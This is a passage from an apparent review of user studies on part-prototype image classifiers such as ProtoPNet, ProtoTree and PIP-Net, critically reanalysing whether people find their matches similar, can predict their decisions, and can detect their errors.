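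*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) tested the AMP model against ProtoPNet and TesNet. AMP is designed to reduce redundancy like the grebe's five necks. It forces the prototype directions of each class to be exactly at right angles, then removes unnecessary ones. Each class starts with ten prototypes, but most CUB images end up activating three and most car images four. Fifty participants judged whether the highlighted regions were distinct, whether the evidence was enough to recognise the subject, and whether the explanation was free of clutter.

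Jia and colleagues report that AMP did significantly better than both rivals. They show the scores only in a chart and don't report the wording of the questions or how they recruited people, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. An explanation with three separate regions was likely to beat one with ten overlapping regions on distinctness and lack of clutter. The judgement on sufficient evidence is more interesting, because removing prototypes could have hurt it.

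In May 2026, *ProDG* reported a test of prototypes that a generative model produces without access to training photographs. On ImageNet, participants distinguished explanations based on the model's strongest classes from those based on random classes more often than chance.

### Designers who test their own models

DisParQ, AMP and ProDG each did well in a study run by their own designers, as did ProtoPool in 2021. ProtoPool's designers, Rymarczyk and colleagues, asked Mechanical Turk workers "How salient is the feature pointed out by the AI system?", and ProtoPool's prototypes scored higher than ProtoTree's. But two years later, in forced choices run by Davoodi and colleagues, workers preferred ProtoTree's prototype to ProtoPool's 64 percent of the time.

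The two studies differed in ways that could explain this reversal without anyone having cheated. A feature can be salient without being an identifying part. The later study also included cars, on which its version of ProtoPool classified badly, and it displayed the prototypes differently. But designers who test their own models choose the question, the rival models, the pictures and the display, and they tend to ask about the quality they built the model to have. AMP prunes prototypes, for example, and its designers asked about clutter. A study that went badly for the new model might also be left out of the paper, so the published record probably looks better than the full set of results would.

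In the *DisParQ* study, participants didn't know which method they were looking at, and all three methods explained the same images. The paper also reports the tie with PIP-Net on CUB and the poor ratings on PartImageNet. These precautions make the result more credible than a favourable average alone would be, but they can't correct for the choice of task.

Davoodi and colleagues built none of the methods they compared, declared no competing interests and released their anonymised data. Sinhamahapatra's team also tested models built by others. However, the newest model in either study is ProtoPool, from December 2021. For the 2026 designs, the evidence about prototype quality comes from their own developers.

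When researchers compare their own method with a rival's and theirs wins, the rival's score deserves more trust, because they had no reason to inflate it. The best example is PIP-Net's 60 percent in the finding task, which is more than twice what guessing would give, even though the team had an interest in beating PIP-Net and used a network that PIP-Net's designers didn't choose.

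## Whether people agree that the matched parts look alike

A match helps to explain a decision only if both regions show the same thing. Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet's closest matches across all of CUB generally share one concept. For one prototype, the closest regions were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. But these were the best matches among thousands of photographs, while a user sees the best match within a single photograph. The model always returns a match, even a poor one, because the similarity score is a maximum.

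### What online workers accepted

Davoodi and colleagues tested such matches in the second part of their 2023 study, using the same seven methods and three datasets as their prototype experiment. Workers saw two matches side by side and chose the one whose marked regions were conceptually closer. The instructions gave a face paired with a cat's paws as an example of a bad match. The researchers used only the prototypes that mattered most to the model's decision, because others might have no counterpart in the photograph. For ACE, they showed two segments from one of its groups.

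After 1,156 forced choices, the researchers added the options "Both" and "None" and collected 1,984 more judgements.

| Method | Chosen when workers had to pick one | Accepted when "Both" and "None" were allowed |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 71.88% | 42.98% |
| ProtoPNet | 64.47% | 40.41% |
| SPARROW | 43.89% | 36.74% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 46.12% | 35.03% |
| ProtoTree | 51.93% | 34.97% |
| ProtoPool | 48.25% | 31.71% |
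| ACE | 22.63% | 30.56% |

Workers accepted fewer than half of the matches from every method. Each method appeared in roughly 570 of the open comparisons, so the percentages in the last column are accurate to within about 4 points. TesNet's lead over ProtoPNet could easily be due to chance, but its acceptance rate is too far below 50 percent for chance to explain the gap. ProtoPNet, the oldest of the six classifiers, came second in both versions, so most redesigns up to 2021 had not made the matches more convincing to people.

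Workers accepted 90 percent of ProtoTree's prototypes but only 35 percent of its matches. Part of that drop may be harmless, because ProtoTree also uses the absence of a prototype as evidence. If the researchers showed workers some prototypes that the tree had judged absent, those matched regions should look different.

The wording of the task could have lowered all the figures. Workers were asked to select the closer match, or "Both" if both had similar regions, so someone who saw two good matches might have picked only the better one. But workers accepted 36 percent of matches on average, or 0.72 per comparison of two, so they must have answered "None" at least 28 percent of the time. In the prototype experiment, which had similar wording, they accepted about 1.36 prototypes per comparison, so they must have answered "Both" at least 36 percent of the time. Since workers were evidently willing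 to answer "Both", most of the drop is probably real.

The study does not report how often workers accept matches chosen by a person, such as the heads of two birds of the same species. TesNet's 43 percent would look less bad if that ceiling were 70 percent than if it were 95 percent.

### Human ratings and model scores

Even if many matches look poor, the similarity score could still be useful if it is higher for the matches people find closer. Kim and colleagues checked this in *HIVE* by comparing the scores with participants' ratings from 1 to 4. According to the supplementary material, the ProtoPNet used a ResNet-34 network and classified 79.9 percent of CUB test images correctly, while the ProtoTree classified 81.7 percent correctly.

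ProtoTree's scores always lie between 0 and 1, so Kim and colleagues could compare them directly with the ratings. The correlation was 0.06, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, so the scores accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in the ratings. Absent prototypes don't explain the low correlation, since they should get both low scores and low ratings, which would raise it.

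ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable from one photograph to another, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation. The correlation was −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task. If rank 1 is the model's closest match and 4 is the highest human rating, perfect agreement would be −1, so both results point toward agreement. The supplement's description of the result as "no significant negative correlation" fits this reading.

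Kim and colleagues concluded that there is a gap between ProtoPNet's judgements and people's, because neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and p = 0.12). But these p-values are what a sample of ten would give, so the calculation probably used one average rating for each of the ten positions in the model's ranking. With ten data points, a rank correlation must be stronger than about −0.65 to be significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval around −0.52 runs from roughly −0.87 to 0.16. The true relationship could be strong or absent. The evidence for a gap in *HIVE* comes mainly from ProtoTree.

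Participants' similarity ratings were consistent with their decisions. In ProtoPNet's distinction task, they gave an average rating of 2.9 to the matches of the class they chose and 2.1 to those of the classes they rejected. So they used the explanations as intended, picking the species whose prototypes looked most like the bird. This strategy leads to the model's answer only when the user's similarity judgments agree with the model's similarity scores.

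### Accuracy without resemblance

A part-prototype model can be accurate even when its matches look nothing alike, because it only has to tell the classes apart. Suppose a ProtoPNet has one wolf prototype and one fox prototype. In a new photograph, the squared distance from the nearest patch is 3 for the wolf prototype and 5 for the fox prototype. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, the similarity scores are

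$$\log\frac{3+1}{3+0.0001} \approx 0.29 \qquad \log\frac{5+1}{5+0.0001} \approx 0.18$$

The highest possible score is 9.21, so neither prototype closely matches any part of the photograph. The model still classifies the animal as a wolf, and if that is correct, the training objective does little to change the model.

While preparing their experiments, Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet on their seven ImageNet classes with only seven prototypes, one per class. The model reached about 88 percent accuracy, but the researchers themselves saw very little resemblance between the prototypes and the regions they matched. They didn't report ratings from workers for this version.

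The case also shows a drawback of keeping explanations short. Seven prototypes are far easier to read than 2,000, but each one has to match every photograph of its class. The network can achieve this by learning to encode a wolf's ear and a wolf's tail as nearly the same vector, which gives the match a high score even though a person sees two different parts.

### Noise and compression

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, had already shown that the model's similarity scores can differ from how similar the parts look to people. They reasoned that when one person explains a decision by pointing to similar parts, the explanation works only if the listener finds the parts similar for the same reasons. For ProtoPNet to be interpretable in this way, it should rate two patches as similar exactly when a person finds them similar. They tested both directions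 of this requirement on CUB, with ProtoPNets built on ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. *HIVE* later used their ResNet-34 model.

In the first test, the researchers took a correctly classified photograph in which the model had matched a head prototype to the bird's head. They searched for pixel changes of at most 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale that would lower the prototype's score at the head and raise it somewhere else. After 40 rounds of adjustment, the photograph looked the same to a person and the model still named the right species, but the model now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the head.

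To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 photographs and counted a photograph as a success if they could move at least one. They succeeded for 99.5 percent of photographs with ResNet-18 and 93 percent with ResNet-34. The rate for a single prototype could be much lower, because each photograph allowed five attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 41 percent chance of success on each would produce the 93 percent rate.

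Training the models on deliberately altered images reduced the success rates to 34 and 27 percent, but it also reduced accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8 to 56.3 percent for ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent for ResNet-34.

The second test used JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the images of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged, as might happen if a dataset combined two sources. They trained new ProtoPNets on the mixture, then compared the models' responses to compressed and clean versions of the same test photographs. Similarity scores dropped sharply on the clean versions, and other prototypes often became the strongest. Accuracy fell from 80 to 82 percent on test images compressed in the same pattern as the training images to 45 to 50 percent on clean ones.

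The models had apparently learned to use compression as a clue, since it showed which half of the species a bird belonged to. A user would not have learned this from the explanation, which shows a marked part of a bird and a high score. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, largely restored accuracy on clean images and made the scores steadier, but did not fully remove the problem.

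Hoffmann and colleagues judged the results by eye and recruited no participants. This is a small weakness, because hardly anyone would dispute that two almost identical photographs look alike. A larger limitation is that the first test used carefully designed noise, which nobody adds to ordinary bird photographs. The test shows that the model's similarity scores can differ from a person's judgment, but not that they often do. The workers' rejections in the study by Davoodi and colleagues are better evidence about ordinary photographs. The compression test is closer to practice. Hoffmann and colleagues worried most about medical images, where differences between scanners could leave traces like those of compression and a doctor might not notice a nonsensical match.

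### Whether the marked region is the one the model used

A match can also look wrong because the picture misrepresents the comparison. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, examined the receptive field of cells in the feature map, which is the area of the photograph that can influence a cell. They found that the average receptive field is the entire image in most of the networks used for part-prototype models. The smallest average they found among the earlier models was about 70 percent of the image, for VGG-19. So a cell in the position of a woodpecker's head may hold information about the whole bird and the tree behind it, although the display marks only the head.

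The receptive field is an upper limit, and pixels near its centre may matter far more than those at its edge. Carmichael and colleagues therefore measured which pixels the score depends on. They started with an image of random noise and restored the real pixels one at a time, beginning with those the heatmap marked as most important. If the heatmap is accurate, the similarity score should return to its original value after only a few pixels.

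With the usual stretched heatmap, the score often recovered only after most of the image was restored. For one network based on VGG-19, this took 92.9 percent of the pixels, compared with 43.4 percent when Carmichael and colleagues drew the heatmap from the cells' actual receptive fields. The usual box can therefore leave out much of what the score depends on.

Carmichael and colleagues' own model, PixPNet, uses networks with smaller receptive fields, so that a prototype can depend only on a limited area of the image. This reduces accuracy somewhat. A version whose receptive fields cover about 10 percent of the image on average classified 75.3 percent of uncropped CUB photographs correctly, compared with 79.8 percent for a version whose receptive fields cover about half. They describe PixPNet as the only model of its kind that truly localises object parts, but the receptive fields of their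 most accurate version, which scored 81.8 percent, cover 100 percent of the image on average. They tested none of the versions on people and called for human studies.

Davoodi and colleagues drew their outlines from heatmaps of activation on the image and did not check them against the pixels that produced the score. Some of the matches that workers rejected may therefore have been sensible comparisons of whole birds, with outlines that misleadingly showed only a patch of wing and a patch of branch. Others may have been outlined accurately and still made no sense. The acceptance rates can't separate these two cases. The distinction matters little to the user, because in both cases the picture fails to show why the score was high.

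### PIP-Net's remedy

Nauta and colleagues tried to close this gap by first training PIP-Net to assign two mildly altered copies of a patch to the same prototype. For the patch in row $h$ and column $w$, the vectors $z'_{h,w}$ and $z''_{h,w}$ give the probability that it belongs to each prototype in the first and second copy. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\left(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\right)$$

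where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. Suppose there are two prototypes, and the patch gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one copy and 0.8 and 0.2 in the other. The product is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the penalty is 0.30. If the second copy had 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the product would be 0.26 and the penalty 1.35. The penalty reaches zero only when both copies assign the patch to the same prototype with certainty.

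The model could satisfy the first term by assigning every patch to a single prototype, so a second term rewards it for using every prototype at least once in each batch of images. Nauta and colleagues then add the classification objective and keep both terms while the model learns to classify the species.

The method addresses the cause of the problem more directly than pruning or sharing prototypes does. But it compares each patch only with an altered copy of itself, so the model learns to match a beak with a mildly altered image of the same beak. No term in the training loss requires the beaks of two different birds to share a prototype, or a beak and a foot to have different ones. Nauta and colleagues hoped the model would learn this anyway, and as evidence they showed that its prototypes correspond to labelled body parts.

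Tests with people have so far addressed the question indirectly. In *DisParQ*, participants chose among four regions, and 60 percent of the time they picked the one PIP-Net had matched, so its matches don't seem arbitrary to people. But a person can pick the likeliest region without thinking it looks much like the prototype. *LucidPPN* (2024) also included PIP-Net in a user study on CUB, modelled on *HIVE*. The study showed online workers the prototypes for each model's two most probable classes. This task tests how people choose between species and doesn't test the matches separately.

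### Generated prototypes

*ProDG* uses generated images as prototypes, which its designers consider cleaner than cropped patches because patches often include irrelevant background. It explains an already trained classifier, so it is not strictly a part-prototype model. It first recombines the classifier's internal channels without changing any prediction, then adjusts the prompts of an image generator, FLUX.1-schnell, until the generated pictures strongly activate one channel and few others.

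The measure of success is purity, the channel's peak value divided by the length of the whole vector at that location. If a location had only two channels, with values 4 and 3, the purity of the first would be 4 / √(4² + 3²) = 0.8. High purity means that the picture isolates one channel, but a person still might not see the same feature in the photograph being explained.

The user study could have tested whether people agree that the matched parts look alike, but the paper doesn't report the ratings it collected or the number of participants. Participants filled in a Google Forms questionnaire with three examples from ImageNet and three from CUB. They rated from 1 to 5 how similar each prototype was to the input image, whether its feature was visible there, and how well the prototypes in each row fitted together.

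The paper reports how often participants preferred an explanation based on the classifier's strongest classes to one based on random classes. On ImageNet they preferred it 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper lists 57 percent for EPIC and 59 percent for InfoDisent, another prototype method. Accuracy was lower on CUB, which the designers attribute to the similarity between the species.

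The three ImageNet figures may not come from the same experiment. ProDG's p-value fits a sample of about 60 to 80 answers, while EPIC's would require around 500. InfoDisent's standard deviation is 15 points, whereas single right-or-wrong answers would give about 49, so it must describe scores averaged over several questions. ProDG's lead is therefore weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be. The task was also easy in one respect: a random ImageNet class may look nothing like the photograph, so people can reject it without finding the right picture a close match.

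Participants also compared the three methods and said which best reflected the model's decision. The average ranks, where lower is better, were 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC. According to the paper, ProDG differs significantly from InfoDisent but not from EPIC. A test that applies one threshold to every gap can't produce that result, because ProDG's gap to EPIC is more than three times its gap to InfoDisent. The error probably comes from reversing the meaning of the connecting lines in the paper's diagram, in which case ProDG ranked significantly better than EPIC but not significantly better than InfoDisent.

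### Whether the gap has narrowed

The most recent published similarity ratings are middling. In September 2026, the 26 lay users in the *PiPS* study rated its prototypes' similarity to the input image at 3.15 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant "partially similar" and 4 meant "similar". Their average was 3.60 when asked whether the prototype's feature was visible in the image at all. So people could often find the feature without thinking the two pictures looked much alike.

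The designers report that 3.15 is significantly above 3 (p = 0.043). However, their test statistic is far larger than 26 people could produce with one score each, so they must have counted several answers from each person as if they were independent. The p-value is close enough to the threshold that the result might not be significant without that choice. The ratings also concern pixel labelling, so they can't be compared with those for bird classifiers.

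Other designers have measured similarity without asking people. *Engram Memory Network* (October 2026) uses two computed measures of visual similarity, LPIPS and DISTS. On these measures, its model's prototypes resemble the input images 17 percent more closely on average than those of the best earlier model, ProtoPFormer. The paper says human judgements would be the ideal test but are infeasible at this scale.

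The human data therefore do not show that the gap has narrowed. Davoodi and colleagues tested no model newer than 2021, and the later studies used different questions and different kinds of model. The results in *DisParQ* are encouraging, but that study didn't include ProtoPNet, which might also have done well when people only had to choose among four regions. Other researchers could test PIP-Net, PixPNet and DisParQ with Davoodi and colleagues' open comparison, preferably including some matches chosen by people to show how high the acceptance rate can go.

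## Whether people can predict the model's decision

In the last experiment of their 2023 study, Davoodi and colleagues asked online workers to predict a model's decisions. Workers had accepted at most 43 percent of any model's matches, but they correctly predicted the decisions of four of the five models at least 85 percent of the time.

Each worker saw an explanation sheet and guessed which class the model had chosen. The sheet listed a photograph's ten strongest prototypes in order, with their class numbers and their confidences relative to the strongest (100 percent). The 607 sheets covered birds, cars and the seven ImageNet classes. All five models used ResNet-18.

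| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.01% |
| TesNet | 92.86% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.92% |
| SPARROW | 85.40% |
| ProtoPool | 48.77% |

If each model had about 120 sheets, ProtoPNet's figure is uncertain by about 4 points either way and ProtoPool's by about 9. At that sample size, chance could explain ProtoPNet's lead over TesNet but not ProtoPool's lower score. Davoodi and colleagues concluded that people generally understood how the other four models reach a decision. They attributed ProtoPool's result to its shared prototypes, each of which can count towards several classes.

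### The decisions that workers never saw

Nobody can read through 2,000 comparisons, so the researchers used the ten strongest prototypes to represent the whole model. To check that ten were enough, they removed all the others and ran the classification again. They kept a photograph only if the model still predicted the same class, even if that class was wrong.

On CUB, only 12 percent of ProtoPool's decisions stayed the same with ten prototypes, and only 39 percent did even with 100 of its 202. Most of ProtoPNet's and Deformable ProtoPNet's decisions stayed the same with ten.

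Sharing prototypes between classes may explain why ProtoPool needs so many. Suppose two warbler species have nine prototypes in common and differ only in the tenth, which ranks fifteenth by activation in a particular photograph. The model's choice between the two species depends on that prototype, but a sheet with rows for only the ten most active prototypes doesn't include it.

The filter therefore removed the decisions that a short explanation can't account for, which for ProtoPool were 88 percent of those on CUB. For these photographs, the ten visible rows would favor a different class from the model's choice, so a worker who followed them perfectly would answer wrong. If workers got all of these photographs wrong, and if the 48.77 percent held for birds, they would correctly predict 0.12 × 48.77, or about 6 percent, of all ProtoPool's decisions on CUB. The correction would be much smaller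 for ProtoPNet. If 80 percent of its decisions passed the filter, for example, its score would fall from 96 to 77 percent.

The filter probably also changed the mix of subjects in the photographs. The researchers started with one photograph of each of the 200 bird species, and only about 24 of these would pass for ProtoPool at a rate of 12 percent. They also started with 105 photographs from the ImageNet classes. ProtoPool had only 12 prototypes in total for those classes, so keeping ten of them removed very little. ProtoPool's score may therefore reflect the photographs of foxes and wolves more than those of birds.

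### Adding up an invented sheet

A worker could get a high score without looking at the photographs. Suppose a sheet for a woodpecker has ten rows with these class numbers and confidences:

| Class number | Relative confidences of its prototypes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100, 93, 90, 85, 80, 75 | 523 |
| 52 | 96, 88, 78 | 262 |
| 140 | 83 | 83 |

The answer is class 17. A worker could find it without knowing that the picture shows a bird, by adding up the confidences, counting which number appears most often, or copying the number in the first row.

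For a model like ProtoPNet, adding up the confidences isn't just a good guess. Let $S_k$ be the total similarity of class $k$'s prototypes on the sheet and $T$ the total for all ten prototypes. With ProtoPNet's starting weights, which are 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class, the score of class $k$ is

$$S_k - 0.5\,(T - S_k) = 1.5\,S_k - 0.5\,T$$

Since $T$ is the same for every class, the class with the largest $S_k$ scores highest. Converting the similarities to relative confidences divides them all by the same number, so their order doesn't change. The filter guarantees that the class scoring highest on these ten prototypes is also the one the full model predicts. Training makes the weights somewhat unequal, so the method could occasionally fail, but it should nearly always give the right answer.

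The instructions also encouraged this. They explained that the AI chooses a class by "how similar and frequent the prototypes are", and told workers to guess by looking at the class numbers. Workers were paid only if they did sufficiently better than chance, so they had a good reason to use the quickest reliable method.

ProtoPool's low score fits this explanation. Because species share its prototypes, each row of its sheets listed the three classes most closely linked to the prototype. On CUB, 200 species with up to ten prototypes each share a pool of 202, so an average prototype can be used for about ten species. The sheet would then leave out about seven of them, and it didn't show how strongly the prototype counted towards the three it listed. Workers had found ProtoPool's matches only slightly less convincing than Deformable ProtoPNet's. The bigger difference was in how easily they could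 add up the numbers, and their predictions were 41 points worse with ProtoPool.

The last layer of a part-prototype model receives only similarity scores and adds them up, so a worker who does the same has correctly understood that step. Davoodi and colleagues also tested the prototypes and matches separately. But this experiment's result doesn't show that people followed the visual reasoning, and someone who relied on the scores couldn't predict how the model would classify a new photograph without a sheet.

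### The same sheet without pictures

To measure how much the pictures contributed, researchers could randomly assign workers to see either the original sheets or versions with only the class numbers and confidences. If workers predicted 96 percent of ProtoPNet's decisions with either version, the pictures would have added nothing. A drop to 70 percent without the pictures would mean they accounted for 26 percentage points. About 120 sheets per version would be enough to detect a difference of that size.

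A third version could keep the numbers but show pictures from a different bird's sheet. If workers made the same predictions as before, they would evidently not be checking whether the pictures supported the numbers. Davoodi and colleagues ran neither version.

An experiment in *HIVE*, the 2021 study of four explanation methods, suggests how much the printed numbers help. *HIVE* asked participants to predict a model's output only for two heatmap methods, not for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree. One was BagNet, which adds up the evidence for each class from small regions of the image, shows that evidence as a heatmap, and predicts the class with the highest total. Participants therefore only had to pick the reddest of four heatmaps. They chose correctly 50.4 percent of the time for bird photographs that BagNet had classified correctly, and 30.0 percent of the time for those it had classified wrongly,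 which was not significantly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. BagNet's rule is as simple as ProtoPNet's, but participants had to judge the totals by eye instead of reading them as numbers.

### Pictures without numbers

In October 2023, Ma and colleagues did the reverse and hid the class probabilities. They showed Mechanical Turk workers ten randomly chosen bird photographs, each with the most active prototypes for the model's two most probable classes, and asked which class the model had predicted. About 50 workers saw explanations from ProtoPNet, and about 50 others saw explanations from ProtoConcepts, which illustrates each prototype with several patches.

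*LucidPPN* used a similar task in May 2024, with 30 participants for each of two models and ten questions per person. The LucidPPN model handles colour separately from shape and texture, and shows each prototype as five grey patches, a bar of typical colours and five colour patches. Its prototypes correspond to the same body parts in every species, so a user can compare head with head. Its designers had found that altering the hues of the photographs lowered PIP-Net's accuracy on CUB from 83.9 to 53.0 percent. PIP-Net's decisions therefore depend heavily on colour, but users can't see this from its patches.

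*InfoDisent* (2024) tested a method that keeps an existing network's image-processing layers unchanged and retrains the final part so that prototypes can explain the network's decisions. Sixty people per dataset answered 20 questions each.

| Model | Study | Decisions predicted correctly (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Ma and colleagues, October 2023 | 51.5% |
| ProtoConcepts | Ma and colleagues, October 2023 | 62.1% |
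| PIP-Net | *LucidPPN*, May 2024 | 60.0% |
| LucidPPN | *LucidPPN*, May 2024 | 67.9% |
| InfoDisent, birds | *InfoDisent*, September 2024 | 64.7% |
| InfoDisent, ImageNet | *InfoDisent*, September 2024 | 59.3% |

Every result except ProtoPNet's is significantly better than guessing, but the scores are low. If people knew the answer to some questions and tossed a coin for the rest, LucidPPN's score of 67.9 percent would mean they knew 36 percent of the answers, and ProtoPNet's score would mean they knew 3 percent.

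People predicted 96 percent of ProtoPNet's decisions when they had the numbers, but did no better than chance when they had only pictures. The two experiments differ in other ways. The two most probable species for a photograph are often lookalikes, whereas Davoodi and colleagues included cars and large animals and removed the decisions that ten prototypes couldn't explain. Ma and colleagues also used only ten photographs, and another ten might have been easier. These differences would need a very large effect to explain the 44-point gap, and the printed numbers are a more obvious explanation.

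ProtoConcepts' advantage over ProtoPNet is fairly secure (p = 0.003) and suggests that showing several examples of a prototype makes it easier to understand. LucidPPN's advantage over PIP-Net is less certain, because the reported p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether LucidPPN is better. A two-sided test would give about 0.09.

*InfoDisent* compares five models and describes its own performance on CUB as comparable to that of ProtoConcepts and LucidPPN. But the figures come from three studies with different photographs and displays, so they aren't enough to rank the models. The ProDG paper lists its own 73 percent next to a 59 percent that appears to be InfoDisent's ImageNet result, but ProDG's participants only had to reject random classes. In *EPIC* (May 2025), people also did better than chance on its version of the task.

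Participants can also succeed at this task without understanding the model. *LucidPPN* used only photographs that both of its models had classified correctly, so a participant who picked the species that looked most like the bird would be right. To show that people can predict the model's decisions, a study needs to include enough photographs that the model gets wrong and report the results for those photographs separately.

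### Predicting after the explanation is gone

A stricter test would remove the explanation before people make their predictions, so that they must rely on what they have learned about the model's behavior. *VisionLogic* (2025), which explains classifiers through visual concepts rather than part-prototypes, used this design. Participants first studied explanations, then saw only images and predicted the classifier's output. A control group made the same predictions without having seen any explanations.

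The instructions told people that if they saw no explanation, they were in the control group and should do their best. Some people in the control group may have tried less hard as a result, which would make the explanations look more useful than they were.

Even this test wouldn't guarantee that people had learned the right rule, as Baer and colleagues found with time series.

### Following a decision tree

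Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of their prediction experiment because its decisions don't come from a single sum. They considered the tasks in *HIVE* adequate for it, and said Kim and colleagues had found that people could interpret the tree structure. This is true of decision trees in general, but ProtoTree's own results were much worse.

Before introducing ProtoTree, Kim and colleagues taught participants how a decision tree works, using a toy model that classified fruit. The tree had two levels and, according to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, three decision points. They showed participants one worked example and then gave them two exercises, each followed by the correct answer and the reason for it. Participants judged whether the tree's prediction was correct and were right 86.5 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so most of them understood how the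 tree worked.

Participants then examined ProtoTree's explanations for bird photographs and selected the first step in the model's path that they disagreed with. The researchers treated this choice as a judgment of whether the model's prediction was right or wrong, and participants judged correctly 52.8 percent of the time. The score does not measure how often they found the step where the model had gone wrong. With 50 participants and a standard deviation of 19.9 points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 58 percent, so the result is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.33). Participants scored 53.6 percent in the original version, in which they rated each match, so asking about the steps of the tree made little difference.

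Participants probably had trouble with ProtoTree because they had to judge at each fork whether a region of the bird resembled the prototype closely enough to count as present. People's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores. Kim and colleagues concluded that the trouble didn't come from misunderstanding decision trees.

A long path makes this problem worse. Suppose a user agrees with the model at each fork 90 percent of the time, independently of the other forks. The chance of agreeing with all eight steps of a typical path is

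$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

The user would disagree with at least one step in 57 percent of explanations, even if all of them led to the right species. With only two forks on a path, as in the toy tree, the chance of agreeing at both would be 81 percent. ProtoTree's short paths are easier to read than 2,000 comparisons, but a single disagreement can lead the user to a different species. In a model that adds up its matches, the other matches can outweigh a disagreement.

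ProtoTree therefore has no forward simulation result comparable to ProtoPNet's 96 percent. Researchers could get one by showing people the photograph and the prototype at each fork, hiding the model's scores, and asking them to choose branches from the top of the tree until they reach a species.

### Predicting whether a car will drive safely

In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026), Vamshi and Yang compared people who saw prototypes with people who saw no explanation. They studied an AI that drives a car in a simple racing game. The AI compares the current scene with a typical scene for each kind of action, such as accelerating or turning left, and uses the similarities to choose what to do. It converts distance into similarity with essentially the same formula as ProtoPNet, but its prototypes are whole scenes, not parts of images,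 so the study is only indirect evidence about part-prototype models.

One group of 25 people saw the prototype scenes. Another group of 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups rated the same 20 situations on a five-point scale for whether the car would drive safely. Ten situations came from the standard game, in which the car drove safely. The other ten came from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles, in which the car failed.

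The two groups rated the car's safety similarly in familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, the group without prototypes tended to overestimate it, while the group with prototypes rated it more accurately. This wasn't just because prototypes made people more pessimistic, since that would also have lowered their ratings of the familiar situations.

Vamshi and Yang plot their results but don't report averages or significance tests. If people's average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a difference of up to about 0.45 points between groups of this size could be due to chance.

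The design also makes it unclear how the prototypes helped. Every familiar situation was safe and every unfamiliar one ended in failure, so participants could do well just by noticing which scenes looked unfamiliar. The prototypes may have made this easier by showing what an ordinary track looks like. A few ordinary screenshots, not presented as explanations, might have worked equally well. A better study would show such screenshots to the control group and include unfamiliar roads that the car handles safely and familiar ones where it crashes.

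## Whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones

Predicting a model's answer is a different skill from noticing that the answer is wrong. When a part-prototype model mistakes one sparrow species for another, the wrong species has the highest total score, so a user who follows the explanation will make the same mistake.

*HIVE*, a 2022 conference paper, is the main test of whether lay users notice such mistakes. Each of its 19 studies tested one of four methods on 50 Mechanical Turk workers: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, or one of two heatmap methods, BagNet and GradCAM. GradCAM's heatmap marks the regions that contributed most to an ordinary network's prediction. On average, the workers rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

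### What participants saw

The ProtoTree that Kim and colleagues used had 511 decision points and paths of up to ten steps, which people in pilot studies found overwhelming. So the researchers had the online workers in the distinction task make only the last two decisions. They also changed the tree's horizontal path into a vertical one that people could scroll through.

ProtoPNet needed heavier cuts. The researchers first pruned 331 of its 2,000 prototypes, then showed the prototypes of one class in the agreement task and four classes in the distinction task, instead of all 200 classes. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, they also left out the heatmaps, scores, weights and class totals in both tasks, so participants saw only each prototype next to the matching region.

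Before starting, participants read a plain-language description of the method and saw one explanation of a right prediction and one of a wrong one, so they knew the model made mistakes. Participants took 13.6 minutes on average with ProtoPNet, even in its shortened form, which was about twice as long as with either heatmap method. They took 10.4 minutes with ProtoTree.

### Believing right and wrong predictions

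In the agreement task, each participant judged five right and five wrong predictions. With ProtoPNet's explanations of bird photographs, participants believed 73.2 percent of the right predictions and 53.6 percent of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree's explanations, they believed 66.0 percent of the right predictions and 62.8 percent of the wrong ones.

These percentages mix two things: how readily people believe any prediction, and how well they tell right from wrong. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates them. If $H$ is the share of right predictions that people believe and $F$ is the share of wrong ones, the measure of how well they tell the two apart is

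$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. For ProtoPNet, $d'$ is 0.62 − 0.09, or about 0.5. A $d'$ of 0 means that people can't tell right predictions from wrong ones at all. If half the predictions were right, a person with no bias towards believing or doubting them would judge 60 percent correctly at ProtoPNet's $d'$, 69 percent at a $d'$ of 1, and 90 percent at a $d'$ of about 2.6.

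Kim and colleagues did not calculate $d'$. The estimates below are rough because they come from the published group averages, not individual answers.

| Explanation of bird photographs | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.1 |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
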